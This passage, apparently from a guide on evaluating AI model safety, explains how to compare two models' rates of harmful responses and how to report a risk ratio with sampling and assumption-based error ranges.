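Overestimating risk can be a sensible precaution for one model, but in a comparison, an overestimate for A makes B look safer relative to A than it is. An evaluator who most wants to avoid releasing a worse model should penalize underestimates of B and overestimates of A. They could use α = 2 for B and α = 1 for A, since α = 1 exactly swaps the two penalties in the row for α = 2. Parulekar and Liu designed the loss for individual estimates, so this would extend their method.

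### Reporting the risk ratio

Suppose an evaluator estimates that A gives a poison recipe 10 times per million responses and B 2.5 times, a B-to-A risk ratio of 0.25. The ratio has a relative standard error of 15%, so its 95% sampling interval is 0.19 to 0.34. This interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the search and the judge work equally well on both models and that users will keep asking similar questions.

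The evaluator planted 20 failures in a copy of each model, and the search found 18 in A and 16 in B. The judge caught 48 of 50 known failures from A and 44 of 50 from B. The evaluator can't test how usage will change after release, so they allow for a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The table shows how far the true ratio could be from the estimate because of each source of error.

| Source of error | Basis | Multiply the ratio by |
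|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 95% interval | 0.75 to 1.34 |
| Unequal search | 95% interval from planted failures | 0.86 to 1.46 |
| Unequal judging | 95% interval from known failures | 0.97 to 1.23 |
| Changes in usage | Judgement | 0.67 to 1.5 |

The report could then read: "We estimate that B fails 0.25 times as often as A. Sampling error alone gives a range of 0.19 to 0.34. Errors in our assumptions alone could give a range of 0.14 to 0.67. Both sources of error together could give a range of 0.10 to 0.90." The last two ranges are deliberately cautious because they assume every error is at its limit in the same direction.

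Keeping the two kinds of error separate helps the evaluator decide what to do next. Collecting four times as many responses would narrow the sampling range to between 0.22 and 0.29 but leave the range from assumptions unchanged, so planting more failures would probably be more useful. The table also leaves out failures that the search can't reach and that don't resemble the planted ones. If only B has such failures, they would have to occur 7.5 times per million responses to make the two models equally risky.
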